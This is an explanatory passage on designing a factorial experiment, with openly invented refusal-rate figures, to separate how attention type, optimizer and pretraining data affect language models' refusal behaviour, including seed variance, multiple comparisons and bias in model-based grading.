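To separate the causes, an experimenter needs models in which they vary independently. For example, the experimenter could choose two types of attention (softmax and a linear hybrid), two optimizers (AdamW and Muon) and two mixtures of pretraining text. Training every combination with three random seeds would take 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 runs. All 24 models would then get the same post-training and tests.

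The refusal rates below are invented to show how the analysis works. Each is the percentage of a fixed set of borderline requests that one model refused.

| Data | Attention | Optimizer | Three seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Softmax | AdamW | 20, 24, 22 | 22 |
| A | Softmax | Muon | 27, 23, 28 | 26 |
| A | Hybrid | AdamW | 25, 20, 21 | 22 |
| A | Hybrid | Muon | 24, 30, 27 | 27 |
| B | Softmax | AdamW | 33, 37, 35 | 35 |
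| B | Softmax | Muon | 36, 41, 40 | 39 |
| B | Hybrid | AdamW | 38, 33, 34 | 35 |
| B | Hybrid | Muon | 42, 37, 38 | 39 |

Suppose an observer has only two finished models to compare, a softmax model trained with AdamW on data A (22 percent) and a hybrid trained with Muon on data B (39 percent). The 17-point gap could come from the attention, the optimizer or the data. Comparisons between released models from different laboratories have the same problem, and differences in post-training are another possible cause.

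The full set of runs separates the effects of the optimizer, the data and the attention. The optimizer's effect is the average of the 12 Muon runs minus the average of the 12 AdamW runs, which is 32.75 − 28.5 = 4.25 points. Each group contains both kinds of attention and both kinds of data equally often, so their influences cancel out. The same calculation gives 12.75 points for the data and 0.25 for the attention.

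The spread between seeds shows which of these differences could be chance. Within each combination, only the seed changes. Pooled over all eight combinations, the standard deviation $s$ between seeds is 2.55 points. The standard error of a difference between two groups of 12 runs is then

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12}} = 2.55 \times 0.41 \approx 1.04$$

Multiplying the standard error by 2.1, the usual factor for this number of runs, gives a 95 percent margin of about 2.2 points. In this invented example, the optimizer does affect refusal, but only a third as much as the data does. The attention has no detectable effect, and the experiment makes an effect of more than about 2.5 points unlikely.

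Comparing only one AdamW run with one Muon run could have led to the wrong conclusion. With data A and softmax attention, the second AdamW run refused 24 percent of requests and the second Muon run refused 23 percent, which would suggest that Muon slightly lowers refusal. But the third Muon run's refusal rate was 8 percentage points higher than the first AdamW run's.

The design can also show whether one choice changes the effect of another, as Sun of MiniMax warned it might. In the example, the hybrid's refusal rate is 0.5 points higher than the softmax model's with data A and the same with data B. That difference is well within the margin of about 4.4 points, so there is no sign of an interaction. The margin is twice as wide as before because this comparison uses four groups of 6 runs, so detecting a small interaction would take more seeds.

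Each optimizer needs its own well-tuned step size, or the comparison would only show that one of them had poor settings. The experimenter should also save earlier checkpoints so that models can be compared at equal loss. Post-training each of the 24 pretrained models twice, once with each optimizer, produces 48 finished models without any more pretraining runs.

The tests should cover conflicting instructions in long sessions, flattery, admissions of ignorance, and refusals of requests whose wording hides their purpose. Testing these four dispositions against three possible causes gives 12 comparisons, and at the 95 percent level there is nearly an even chance that at least one will look significant by accident. The experimenter should decide in advance which comparisons matter most and repeat any surprising result with new seeds.

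Using a language model to grade the answers can also bias the results. Goel and colleagues found that model judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A softmax transformer judge might favor the softmax models, so people should check a sample of its grades from every group.

A large laboratory could afford to train 24 models with 8 billion weights each, which would cost about $2.4 million at the price of Allen-Zhu's runs. Smaller models would be far cheaper, but their results might not hold for models as large as K3 or DeepSeek-V4.

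The same 24 models could also show whether two designs fail in the same cases, since designs with equal refusal rates might refuse different requests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two softmax models differing only in their seed make the same decision on 85 percent of the requests, while a softmax model and a hybrid trained on the same data agree on only 70 percent. The hybrid would then be a more independent check on the softmax model than a second softmax run.
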